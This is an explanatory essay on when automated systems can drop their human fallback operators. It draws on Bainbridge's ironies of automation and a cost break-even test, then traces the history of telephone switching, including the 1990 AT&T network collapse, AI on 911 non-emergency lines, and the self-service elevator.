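# When automation no longer needs a human fallback: telephones, elevators, metros, trading floors and general AI

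## What a human fallback does and when it stops being worth keeping

A human fallback is a person who stays at or near an automatic system to take over from it, correct it or rescue people when it fails. For example, the night operator of an automated chemical plant sits in a control room, watches displays on which very little happens and copies readings into a log. On most nights nothing goes wrong, but when something does, the operator has to find the fault and then either steady the process by hand or shut it down. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connected this with skill. Operators who keep their skill know that they can take over, but without it the job is both very boring and highly responsible.

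Telephone exchanges, elevators, metro trains and trading floors all once had people standing by as a fallback in some form, and later lost them. Driverless taxis are losing theirs now. It is much less clear whether the same could happen with general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that people can give open-ended tasks in many fields.

The post is the job at the machine, and its functions are the separate things its holder did, such as watching the readings, diagnosing a fault or calling the fire brigade. A post is retired when it is abolished for both normal and abnormal operation, so that nobody stands by on site. A plant that runs empty on quiet nights but brings in an operator whenever forecasters expect a storm has not retired the post. A function can continue after the post is retired. If an engineer in another town still diagnoses the plant's faults over a data link, that work is a residual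 human role.

The value of a human fallback depends largely on whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can enter on failure in which nobody is in immediate danger. A stopped train is the usual example, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. For processes that must keep running while someone brings them back under control, the speed of failure matters. If the process can run safely without intervention for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do. Where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought that nobody should build the plant. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study that similarly found that automation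 may respond better when time is critical, and a person in most other cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that an organisation able to delay a decision safely, or to suspend a service, may need only a small human reserve or none.

### Reasons for keeping a person

Some reasons for human involvement are instrumental, meaning that people want a human there for the results. Others are intrinsic, meaning that people value the involvement itself. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on people who take part in algorithmic decisions, makes roughly this distinction between two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human presence makes a decision about a person more humane whatever the human does, while in the weaker version the human has to do something useful, such as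 hearing the affected person's side. Better machines can undercut the weaker version without affecting the strong one. This section covers the instrumental reasons because better machines can remove them.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play. Several correspond to the six instrumental reasons that follow.

- Catching errors. Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud with no human involved, and an audit later found 93 percent of its accusations wrong. Where a human reviewed the case, the figure was 44 percent. The reviewers helped, and still let a great many bad accusations through.
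- Handling situations outside the design. Every automatic system has an operating domain, the range of situations for which engineers designed it and somebody approved it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the estimate does not apply.
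- Bringing people to safety. Crootof and colleagues write of a resilience role, in which a human acts as the backstop when the system breaks down. Pilots who take over from a faulty autopilot do this by controlling the machine. On the ground it may mean opening a door and leading people out.
- Answering for the outcome. A person who has the power, information, judgment and time to decide can fairly carry the responsibility. Without these the person is only a "liability sponge", a phrase that the article takes from M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang. After a US destroyer with an error-prone navigation system collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequence.
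- Reassuring users. Bainbridge expected people to remain in some automated systems because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. A reassuring person need not be an effective one. In what Crootof and colleagues call the stand-in role, the human's presence demonstrates that somebody has done something about the risk, whether or not the risk has gone down.
- Checking those who own the system. A human operator can refuse an order or report it. This is not among the nine roles, but the article does discuss what it would take. Some workers have authority, reporting channels and whistleblower protection. Others share the outlook of the organisation so thoroughly that their presence is very unlikely to change what it does.

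Posts also last for reasons not on this list. One is custom, where a rule or habit outlives the hazard behind it. Another is bargained employment, where a union or profession wins the right to keep people at the machine to preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role and observe that its defenders often present it as error correction. The two purposes can coincide, but they call for different remedies, since a lawmaker worried about errors could demand a better machine. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, describes a wave of bills in particular sectors, continuing into 2026, that would require a human in the loop and that unions regard as vital protection against job loss. Because of such protection, an employer may abolish a post well after the instrumental reasons for it have gone.

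### The break-even test

An owner deciding whether to keep a fallback can set the harm that the person prevents against the harm and cost that the person adds. The fallback is worth keeping while

f × c × L > e × M + w

On the left, f is the number of failures a year, c the share the person catches, and L the loss from each uncaught failure. On the right, e is the number of harmful errors the person adds each year, M the loss from each one, and w the yearly cost of the post.

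The numbers in the table are invented. In every row, the person catches 80 percent of failures (c = 0.8), makes one harmful error every ten years (e = 0.1), each costing $100,000, and is paid $50,000 a year.

| Failures a year (f) | Loss per failure (L) | Loss prevented a year | Harm and cost added a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $60,000 | Keep the person |
| 0.1 | $200,000 | $16,000 | $60,000 | Retire the post |
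| 0.1 | $10 million | $800,000 | $60,000 | Keep the person |

If each failure costs $200,000, a human fallback breaks even at three failures every eight years, so it isn't worth keeping for a machine that fails once in ten years. It would be worth keeping for the same machine if each failure cost $10 million, so a low failure rate alone isn't enough reason to drop the fallback.

Wages make up most of the added cost in this example, but the person's own errors can also make a fallback not worth keeping. With one $200,000 failure every ten years, an unpaid person would still be worth having, because they would prevent $16,000 of harm a year and cause $10,000. If failures are rarer than one in sixteen years, even an unpaid person does more harm than good. People do add errors to good automation. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* cites a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues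 in which AI alone was substantially better at detecting fake hotel reviews than AI with a human in the loop. Detecting fake reviews is a judgement task with no emergency, so this is weak evidence about how large e might be in a control room.

L has to include the harm to everybody, passengers and neighbours as well as the owner, but an owner deciding alone may leave out the harm to others. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, simulated an organisation whose staff back up an automatic checker. When the organisation bore all the harm from missed errors, its staff caught 50 percent of errors at the moment the checker failed. When it bore 30 percent, it maintained much less of their skill, and they caught 23 percent. It is also hard to establish f once it is very low.

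The test also relies on averages, whereas a regulator might prefer a floor, such as a rule that people must always be able to catch half of all errors when the checker is down. In the simulation, this floor added nothing to the organisation's lowest achievable cost with the two weaker checkers, but about 15 percent with the best one. The six reasons also don't fit the formula equally well. Errors, unusual situations and rescues are easy to include. Reassurance and accountability can be included only if someone puts a price on them, such as the fares lost when passengers stay away. The check on owners hardly fits at all, because it would restrain the same owner who does the calculation.

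### Why the share caught falls as failures become rare

In the table c stayed at 0.8 while failures became five times rarer. Bainbridge gives several reasons to doubt that it would.

Operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, a former expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and will have to take over when the process is already misbehaving. Knowledge decays too, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on monitors who had once been manual operators, and whose skills later generations could not have. *AI Agents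 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises a similar worry that people who hand their tasks to AI agents may never become expert in them.

Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. Someone who must act at once on an alarm has no such time and decides on minimal information. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the plant, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

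Later experiments on visual search have measured part of the effect. Participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, and the experimenter varies how often one appears. Miss rates have climbed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when targets become rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than their average, since small studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either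 10 or 50 percent of trials, and regularly asked them whether their minds were on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. Both papers support Bainbridge on the direction of the effect, but they cannot give its size for a machine that fails once in ten years, because even a target on one trial in fifty is far more frequent than that.

Skill can also fall because an organisation sensibly stops paying for it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the better the automatic checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, and the less practice it makes sense to buy. The simulated organisation with the best checker caught 99.3 percent of errors in normal running, against 86.8 percent for the one with the weakest. When the checker first failed, staff at the organisation with the best checker caught 21.5 percent of errors, against 75.0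 percent at the one with the weakest. The closest measurement Gan and Gan cite comes from colonoscopy, where doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after AI assistance was introduced. That study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could account for some of the drop.

A fallback can therefore stop being worth keeping while the machine still needs one. For the machine that fails once in ten years at a loss of $10 million, the post pays for itself only while c is above 0.06. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that years without practice bring c down to 0.05. The person now prevents $50,000 of loss a year but adds $60,000 of harm and cost, so abolishing the post saves $10,000 a year. Failures would still cost $1 million a year on average, nearly all of which the person would not have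 prevented.

The owner might do better to pay for practice. If another $100,000 a year brought c back up to 0.5, the post would prevent $500,000 of loss for $160,000. Some regulators require such practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Owners can also plant failures for operators to find. Airport screening systems already project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering known targets through a search task helped people find the real ones. The benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling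 the real ones, which is a serious limit when the aim is to prepare for unexpected failures. Bainbridge had seen the same limit in simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She also suspected that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, might require the greatest investment in training their operators, in which case w would rise as f falls.

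## Telephone operators and automatic switching

In the first decades of the telephone, a call went through only if an operator joined two wires. When dial telephones arrived, the remaining operators became a fallback for callers who misdialled, could not find a number or met a fault on the line. Both jobs have almost disappeared in the United States, but people still answer emergency calls, which operators used to handle.

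### Connecting a call by hand and by dial

Every subscriber's line ran to a local exchange and ended at a socket on a switchboard. When a caller lifted the handset, a light came on there, and an operator plugged in and asked for the number, which in a large city consisted of an exchange name and four digits. If the line was within her reach, she could connect the call herself. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a study of the American company AT&T, reports that in most other cases this "A" operator passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the circuit. Some calls to other exchanges also needed a "tandem" operator in between. The "A" operator then monitored the call, timed it and wrote the billing ticket. At peak times she might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, while a "B" operator handled 800 to 1,000.

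Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical replacement for the telephone operator in 1889. According to industry lore, the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and steered Strowger's customers to him. His system later came to work with a rotary dial, which sends one electrical pulse for a 1, two for a 2, and so on. On an exchange with 10,000 lines, a caller who dials 4725 sends four pulses, then seven, then two, then five.

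1. Lifting the handset connects the caller to a free selector, a switch whose metal arm can climb to any of ten levels and then sweep across ten contacts.
2. The 4 sends four pulses, and each lifts the arm one level. The arm then sweeps along the fourth level until it finds a free path to a second selector, which serves only numbers beginning with 4.
3. The 7 lifts the second selector's arm to its seventh level, where it finds a free path to a final switch serving the hundred numbers from 4700 to 4799.
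4. The final switch uses both remaining digits. The 2 lifts its arm two levels and the 5 turns it to the fifth contact, which is the line wanted.
5. If that line is free, the switch rings it. If not, the caller hears a busy tone.

No single switch has to reach all 10,000 lines, because each digit narrows the choice to a tenth of the remaining lines. An operator, by contrast, needed a colleague for any socket she could not reach.

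### Why manual switching broke down at scale

An exchange with n lines has to allow for n(n−1)/2 possible connections. A typical exchange served up to about 10,000 lines, which makes 49,995,000 possible connections. Doubling the lines roughly quadruples that number, and a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections.

Most of these pairs never speak to each other, so the formula does not measure how many calls operators had to handle, but it does indicate how hard each call was to place. As a city grew, each call took more labour because operators had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names, and more calls needed several operators. Feigenbaum and Gross approximate the cost of manual service as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers, which probably overstates the growth but gets its direction right.

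AT&T was also running short of people. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Almost all the operators it hired were young, white, American-born women who met strict criteria, and up to 40 percent of them left each year. In 1930 one of its managers, Orbach, warned that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

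The role of wages is less clear. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, a history in the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, thinks that wage inflation during and after the First World War was probably the main reason AT&T changed its mind about automation. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs were no quicker to automate. But a comparison between cities would hardly show the effect of a nationwide rise in wages, which could still have influenced AT&T's head office.

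### Ninety years from invention to completion

AT&T and its regional companies, together known as the Bell System, took most of a century to convert.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents mechanical switching |
| 1892 | First commercial automatic exchange opens in La Porte, Indiana |
| 1894 | The original Bell patents expire, and thousands of independent companies enter the market |
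| 1917 | AT&T's engineers recommend mechanical switching for local calls in large cities |
| November 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32 percent of Bell telephones on dial |
| 1940 | 60 percent on dial |
| June 1978 | The last AT&T exchange converts, on Santa Catalina Island, California |

Price dates the start of Bell's conversion slightly later, to its first fully automated office in December 1921. Other countries were no faster. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's conversion lasted from 1912 to 1991.

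Small independent companies adopted automatic switching first, although large firms can usually spread the cost of new equipment over more customers. Strowger had offered his system to Bell, which did not reply. Bell concentrated on the big cities and sold a personal service, and its managers thought that dialling pushed work onto the customer. The independents served small towns and rural areas, and advertised automatic calls as cheaper, more private and free of operators' mistakes.

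Price also argues that early automatic equipment suited small networks because its cost per customer rose as an exchange grew. Feigenbaum and Gross argue nearly the opposite, that automation saved the most money in large cities, where manual service was most complicated. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different periods. Around 1900, a village exchange that wanted to offer night service had to pay an operator to handle a few calls, and a small switch could do the job cheaply. In its own trials in those years, AT&T found no real savings and no better service than operators gave. By about 1917, the equipment matched operators on speed and errors, and the company's estimates suggested that it could save money in large cities.

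Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons for the rest of the delay. The first is that switching was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls for billing, and their wages were the main variable cost behind the prices that regulators approved. Telephone sets, directories and numbering were all designed for calls answered by a person. Callers could ask for an exchange by name, but they could not dial the name until AT&T put letters beside the digits. Converting an exchange typically took two or three years of preparation, after which workers moved the wires to the new equipment in a few minutes.

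The paper uses a small model with one activity that depends on switching, such as billing. Automating switching saves α/2 of the activity's unit cost, automating billing saves another α/2, and using the same method for both, whether manual or automatic, saves β. With everything manual, the unit cost is 1 − β. If the firm automates only switching, it loses β and the cost is 1 − α/2. If it automates both, the cost is 1 − α − β. With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only switching would therefore raise the firm's costs, although automating both would cut them by almost a quarter. Whether the firm automates both depends on the fixed cost of the equipment and the size of the market that has to pay for it.

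Market size is the second part of the explanation. If the cost of manual service rises with the square of the number of subscribers, a town a tenth the size of a city saves about a hundredth as much by automating. The order of conversion fits this. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, against 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Santa Catalina, the last to convert, had about 2,000 inhabitants. The data end in 1940, so applying the explanation to the remaining 38 years is an extrapolation.

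Feigenbaum and Gross studied how cutovers affected the workforce. Using more than 26,000 pages from digitised newspapers and an AT&T list of large cities, they identified 688 cities that had converted by April 1940. They combined the conversion dates with census returns from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted before the 1940 census. Smaller cities usually converted all at once, which makes it easier to compare the periods before and after. They compared changes in each converted city with changes over the same years in cities still on manual service, allowing for population and for trends within each state.

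The number of operators fell by nearly half after a cutover, and total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 percent, though the number of clerks and mechanics rose. A companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. But ten years after a cutover, existing operators were less likely to be working, and those who were had more often moved to lower-paid occupations.

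### What happened to the operators' other work

About half of the operators remained after a cutover, and their average age was higher than before. AT&T needed experienced people for the calls that the switches could not handle. Nationally, the number of operators rose for a time because demand for telephone service grew faster than automation removed the work. Price puts the number at about 178,000 in 1920 and 342,000 by mid-century. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the subsequent decline might be nearly over. She did not expect any machine in the foreseeable future to handle credit card calls, conference calls, directory enquiries or long-distance calls from telephone booths. Twenty years later there were 40,000 operators, and by 2019 the telecommunications industry employed 1,460.

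The separate functions ended at different times and in different ways.

- Billing. At each cutover, exchanges handed the operators' timing and ticket-writing to other workers, which helps to explain the growing number of clerks.
- Faults and wrong numbers. "Intercept" operators dealt with bad numbers, cut-off calls and line trouble. Mechanics looked after the new switches, but callers in difficulty still needed somebody to speak to, so dial exchanges had to organise caller assistance separately.
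- Personal errands. In the industry's early decades an operator knew her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. She made wake-up calls, gave the weather and sports scores, took messages and tried to find people around town. Dialling removed the conversation in which customers had asked for these favours.
- Long distance. Operators kept this work after local calls went automatic. By January 1990 customers were dialling long-distance calls themselves, and AT&T's network handled about 80 million of them on a normal business day.
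- Collect calls. An operator placed these by asking the person called to accept the charge. They depended on operator assistance, which AT&T has since withdrawn from many of its customers.
- Number enquiries. This function has mostly passed to the callers, who now look numbers up online.

AT&T stopped offering operator services to wireless callers in 2021, as Meyersohn reported in *411 is going out of service for millions of Americans*. Verizon, T-Mobile and other large carriers still offered them for a fee at the time of that report. On or after 1 January 2023, AT&T also ended operator and directory assistance on its digital landlines, according to its notice, *Operator and Directory Assistance is ending*. Customers with traditional landlines can still use both for a charge per use. In a letter to Missouri's utility regulator, AT&T's Pritchard (2023) reported that directory assistance use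 had fallen by 90 percent in ten years. An AT&T spokesperson said that nearly all the customers losing the service had internet access. The remaining users presumably included some who did not, and AT&T now offers them only the paid service on traditional landlines.

### Emergency calls and AI

In the early exchanges, a subscriber who needed the police or a doctor only had to pick up the telephone, and the operator would send for them. Operators continued to handle emergencies after the first exchanges switched to automatic equipment. In the United States, trained call-takers at 911 emergency centres now do this work.

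AI has reached emergency call centres mainly through their non-emergency lines, which take noise complaints and questions about police reports. The same staff often answer both lines, so routine calls take time from emergencies. Snohomish County in Washington State has used a voice assistant on its non-emergency line since 2024, and it has handled more than 220,000 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. In March 2026, San Diego County introduced a system that can answer every non-emergency call at once and transfer callers to the 911 queue, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*.

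Norfolk, where AT&T installed its first dial telephones, put AI on its non-emergency line in late September 2026. Its 911 manager, Steven Summerlin, said the software was handling over 40 percent of those calls, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. Callers can ask for a person at any time, and calls that need police or firefighters go to a person. Summerlin said in WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026) that he did not expect AI to take emergency calls during his career, because operators have to gather information directly for the crews they send. He also said the software would not replace staff. The city's police chief told the council in August that 16 of the division's 83 positions were vacant.

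Software assists the people who answer 911 calls. In Colorado Springs it transcribes, translates and summarises calls, while trained staff answer every one, as KOAA reported in *Colorado Springs Police Department launches AI system*. Snohomish County is piloting a tool that suggests questions to the dispatcher. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42 percent of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, a figure that includes centres only considering it. The 740 emergency communications staff who answered the survey broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers, though they have a personal stake in the question. Intrado (2026), a company that sells 911 technology, says that no AI system may dispatch help or close an incident without explicit human authorisation.

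These arrangements still leave some emergency decisions to the software. People sometimes report emergencies on the non-emergency line, and a system that answers that line first has to recognise them. Counts of calls handled do not measure how often it fails to. A single missed emergency can lead to a death, so under the break-even test a human call-taker is worth keeping even if the software rarely makes a mistake.

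### The failure of 15 January 1990

By 1990 computers were switching AT&T's long-distance calls. Its network had 114 large 4ESS switches, which exchanged messages about each call over a separate signalling network. *AT&T Crash Statement*, a technical report by AT&T that Kemp (1990) posted online, describes how the long-distance network failed.

At about 2:30 p.m. on Monday 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. As designed, it paused new calls for four to six seconds to recover and signalled neighbouring switches to send it nothing during that time. It then began sending calls again. Each neighbouring switch had a processor that tracked which switches were working, and the first new call from New York caused it to update its records. A software flaw left the processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth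 of a second of each other in that period, they damaged the processor's data, and it shut down to restart.

Each switch had a backup processor, which took over but ran the same software. Another closely spaced pair of calls knocked it out too, and the whole switch was cut off from the signalling network. Processors in other switches then failed in the same way, and ordinary traffic kept supplying the pairs of calls that triggered more failures.

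AT&T had itself introduced the flaw in mid-December, in an update meant to give all 114 switches faster access to a backup signalling network. *All Circuits are Busy Now*, a later account of the collapse, traces the flaw to one misplaced line of C code in the recovery software. A "break" command stood inside an "if" clause within a "switch" clause. In C, such a command exits the whole "switch" clause, so the program skipped the steps that followed. AT&T had tested the update rigorously in the laboratory, but the tests had not produced this combination of events.

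Engineers at AT&T's network centre in New Jersey first tried their standard procedures, which did not work. Specialists from Bell Labs, the company's research arm, joined them from Illinois, Ohio and New Jersey and used the error messages to work out what was happening. They stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the load on the failing processors. The last link was clear at 11:30 p.m., nine hours after the fault began. On Tuesday AT&T restored the previous version of the software. Its engineers then reproduced the flaw in the laboratory and corrected it.

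*Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported that about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls dialled on the network that day failed. *All Circuits are Busy Now* puts the number of blocked calls at over 50 million. That is hard to reconcile with a normal volume of 80 million calls on a full business day, especially since the failure fell on a public holiday, unless the figure includes repeated attempts. BTW Media, a trade site, notes that later accounts differ and that the record does not establish an audited total.

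AT&T still had operators on duty, and callers could reach them. Neither its report nor Sims's article mentions any attempt to put calls through by hand, so the reasons operators did not do this have to be inferred. The 40,000 operators of 1984 could have handled 8 to 12 million calls an hour if each had worked at the old "A" operator's peak rate, enough on paper for a normal day's traffic. But that rate was for local calls at a switchboard built for the purpose, often with a second operator completing the connection, and AT&T had converted its last manual local exchange twelve years before the outage. An operator who tried to place a long-distance call in 1990 would almost certainly have needed the same 4ESS switches that were failing. Even with spare switchboards, the company would have had to connect them to the network and find people who could work them, a skill that had taken operators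 in the manual era months of practice.

AT&T had therefore lost its manual fallback well before the day it might have needed one. Operators could carry the traffic of a small network and, with growing difficulty, that of the 1920s. Once calls outgrew them, AT&T built the network around machines. Keeping a manual route would have meant maintaining a second network, with its own trained staff, for a failure that might never come. Callers would not have noticed the loss until the afternoon the machines stopped. People still had an essential, residual role that day as engineers repairing the system remotely, but calls failed while they worked.

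Other companies' networks did work as a backup. AT&T's rivals MCI and Sprint used the same kind of switching technology and reported no problems. The Pacific Stock Exchange had designed its trading network to change carriers in such a case and had only minimal interruption. Ordinary customers could also have changed carriers by dialling a short access code, but AT&T's operators refused to tell them so. The operators said that they did not know the codes and that company policy forbade giving out information about a competitor.

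## Elevator operators and the self-service elevator

The failure of AT&T's switches in 1990 blocked calls across the United States. A failed elevator usually strands a few people in one car, so building owners who dismissed their operators took a much smaller risk than the telephone company had. Owners still kept operators for decades after engineers had built elevators that passengers could work themselves, mainly because for a long time these elevators could replace operators only in small buildings. By the early 1950s they could do so in office towers, and operators' jobs then disappeared quickly, in one of the rare cases where automation has ended almost a whole occupation.

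### The operator's tasks and the devices that took them over

An elevator operator in a large building around 1910 drove the car with a lever. The operator chose the direction and, near each stop, moved the lever back to neutral at the right moment so that the car stopped level with the floor. Operators also opened and closed the doors, kept people clear of them, answered the lights or buzzers that showed where passengers were waiting, and drove past those floors when the car was full. They were also on hand if the car got stuck or a passenger misbehaved.

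Engineers automated these tasks one at a time. Most dates in the table are for designs and patent applications, and general use came later.

| Operator's task | Device that took it over | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the car and sending it to a floor | Push buttons in the car and at the landings | 1886–1895 |
| Making sure that the landing doors were shut | Interlock | 1895 |
| Stopping level with the floor | Micro-levelling | Early 1920s |
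| Deciding which calls to answer, and in what order | Collective control | 1925 |
| Guarding passengers from closing doors | Light beams, rubber edges, electrostatic fields, floor mats | 1929–1956 |
| Driving past waiting passengers when full | Full-car bypass | By 1953 |

John Clark, a Boston engineer, applied for a patent on push-button control in 1886. An early part of Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* explains that the user had to hold the button down for the whole trip and let go at the right floor, so the user still did the hard part of the operator's job. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington designed an elevator with a button for each floor that needed only one push. A metal band moved in step with the car over a much shorter distance, and a cam on the band cut the circuit when it reached the switch for the chosen floor. Coyle also put a call button at every landing.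 The passenger's weight on the car floor disconnected these buttons so that nobody could call an occupied car away, which meant the elevator could carry only one person or group at a time.

Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, intended his 1895 elevator system for "unskilled persons", especially in private houses. It had an early form of the interlock, which keeps the car from moving while a landing door is open. A passenger who forgot to close a door could therefore put the elevator out of service. Mailloux added arrows at each landing to show where the open door was, and an alarm at that door that people waiting on other floors could sound.

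The architectural historian Lee Gray, in a later part of *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, counts eight steps in a ride on these early machines. The passenger pressed the call button, opened the doors, stepped in, closed them and pressed a floor button, then opened the doors again, stepped out and closed them. The car could stop accurately only at fairly low speeds. These elevators were good enough for a house or a small apartment building, but not for an office tower during the morning rush. If 200 people arrived within half an hour and each rode alone, with one minute per round trip, the last would get upstairs more than three hours after the first.

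Micro-levelling made stops more accurate by adding a second motor. As the car neared a landing, the main motor cut out and the second brought the car level with the floor, so a fast car could stop as precisely as a slow one. David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, engineers at the elevator company Otis, described a way around the limit of one call at a time in patent applications filed in 1925. Their system, collective control, stored every call and answered them in floor order. If a passenger boarded at the eighth floor to go down, and people on the fifth and third floors had also pressed "down", the car stopped at five and then at three. When a building had two cars, the second started only after the first had collected a certain number of calls. Otis advertised the new controls in 1926 as an advance comparable to the dial telephone.

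The first of the 1925 designs still had an operator, who pressed the floor buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* takes the many switches on the operator's panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings. In May 1925 the inventors applied for patents on a version that passengers could run without an operator. Passengers still had to open the doors by hand, although power doors existed. Gray suggests that manufacturers may have thought power doors unsafe with no operator to watch them.

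Two Otis engineers made the same point in a 1952 patent, noting that the attendant who started the car also guarded passengers from the closing doors. Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* describes the devices that replaced the attendant as a guard. In 1929 Westinghouse, a rival manufacturer, applied for a patent on a light beam across the entrance that made the doors stop and reopen when a passenger interrupted it. Flexible rubber edges did the same but had to touch the person first. In late 1952 Otis introduced its Autotronic elevators, whose door edges produced an electrostatic field, and the doors reversed if anyone came within four inches. Doors that began to close and then sprang back still scared some passengers, so by 1956 installers were laying pressure mats in front of the entrance that kept the doors open until everyone had stepped off.

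An operator with a full car could ignore further calls. Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee with his own firm, worked on a way to do this automatically in 1953, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. Other systems already used weight to detect a full car, but Lerch thought them unsatisfactory because passengers' weights vary so much. The floor of his car consisted of sprung panels, each with a switch underneath, and when people were standing on most of them, the car skipped waiting passengers. Skipping floors does not stop too many people from getting in at one stop, so modern elevators also weigh the load and will not start if it is too heavy.

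Lerch claimed that automatic elevators were much safer than manual ones because doors and levelling no longer depended on human judgment. He had inventions to sell, so his claim is weak evidence. But interlocks and door sensors do prevent one kind of accident that operators could not. Gray told the radio journalist Steve Henn, in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, that people used to leap into departing cars, and that if one tripped and lay half in the doorway, the operator had no time to stop.

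### Why a failed car is usually a stopped car

On an ordinary electric elevator, a spring presses the brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the car is moving. If the power fails, the spring closes the brake automatically. If the car descends too fast, for example because its ropes have broken, a speed governor triggers a second device that grips the guide rails in the shaft. The 1925 Otis cars also had a safety switch on the panel that cut the power to the main motor, slowed the car electrically and then applied a mechanical brake.

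Brakes can fail too, and because the counterweight is heavier than a lightly loaded car, a runaway car may go up. In the great majority of failures, though, the car stops safely between two floors. It does so faster than an operator could act, and nobody has to stay in practice to make it stop.

A stopped car is dangerous in a fire or when a passenger has a heart attack. The 1925 panel for operators had an emergency switch behind glass that let the operator run the car with the doors open if a fire had disabled them. The panel for passengers had no such switch. In modern American buildings, firefighters can take control of the cars with a key, so the person who overrides the normal safeguards is no longer already in the car but arrives after the alarm.

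Trapped passengers also need someone to get them out, and an operator was of limited use because he was trapped with them. He could calm them and signal for help, but he probably could not free them without a mechanic.

### Halfway arrangements

Gray describes dual control as a stopgap for busy buildings. A switch changed the car between lever and push-button operation, so an operator could run it during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers could run it themselves for the rest of the day. The building then needed only one part-time operator. Passengers could work the buttons at any hour, but a push-button car answered one call at a time, whereas an operator could fill it.

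Collective control removed this limit, but Otis sold it both with and without an operator, and fitted power doors only to the operator version. Another 1925 design, for department stores, stopped at every floor automatically, while the operator started the car, worked the doors and announced the goods on sale.

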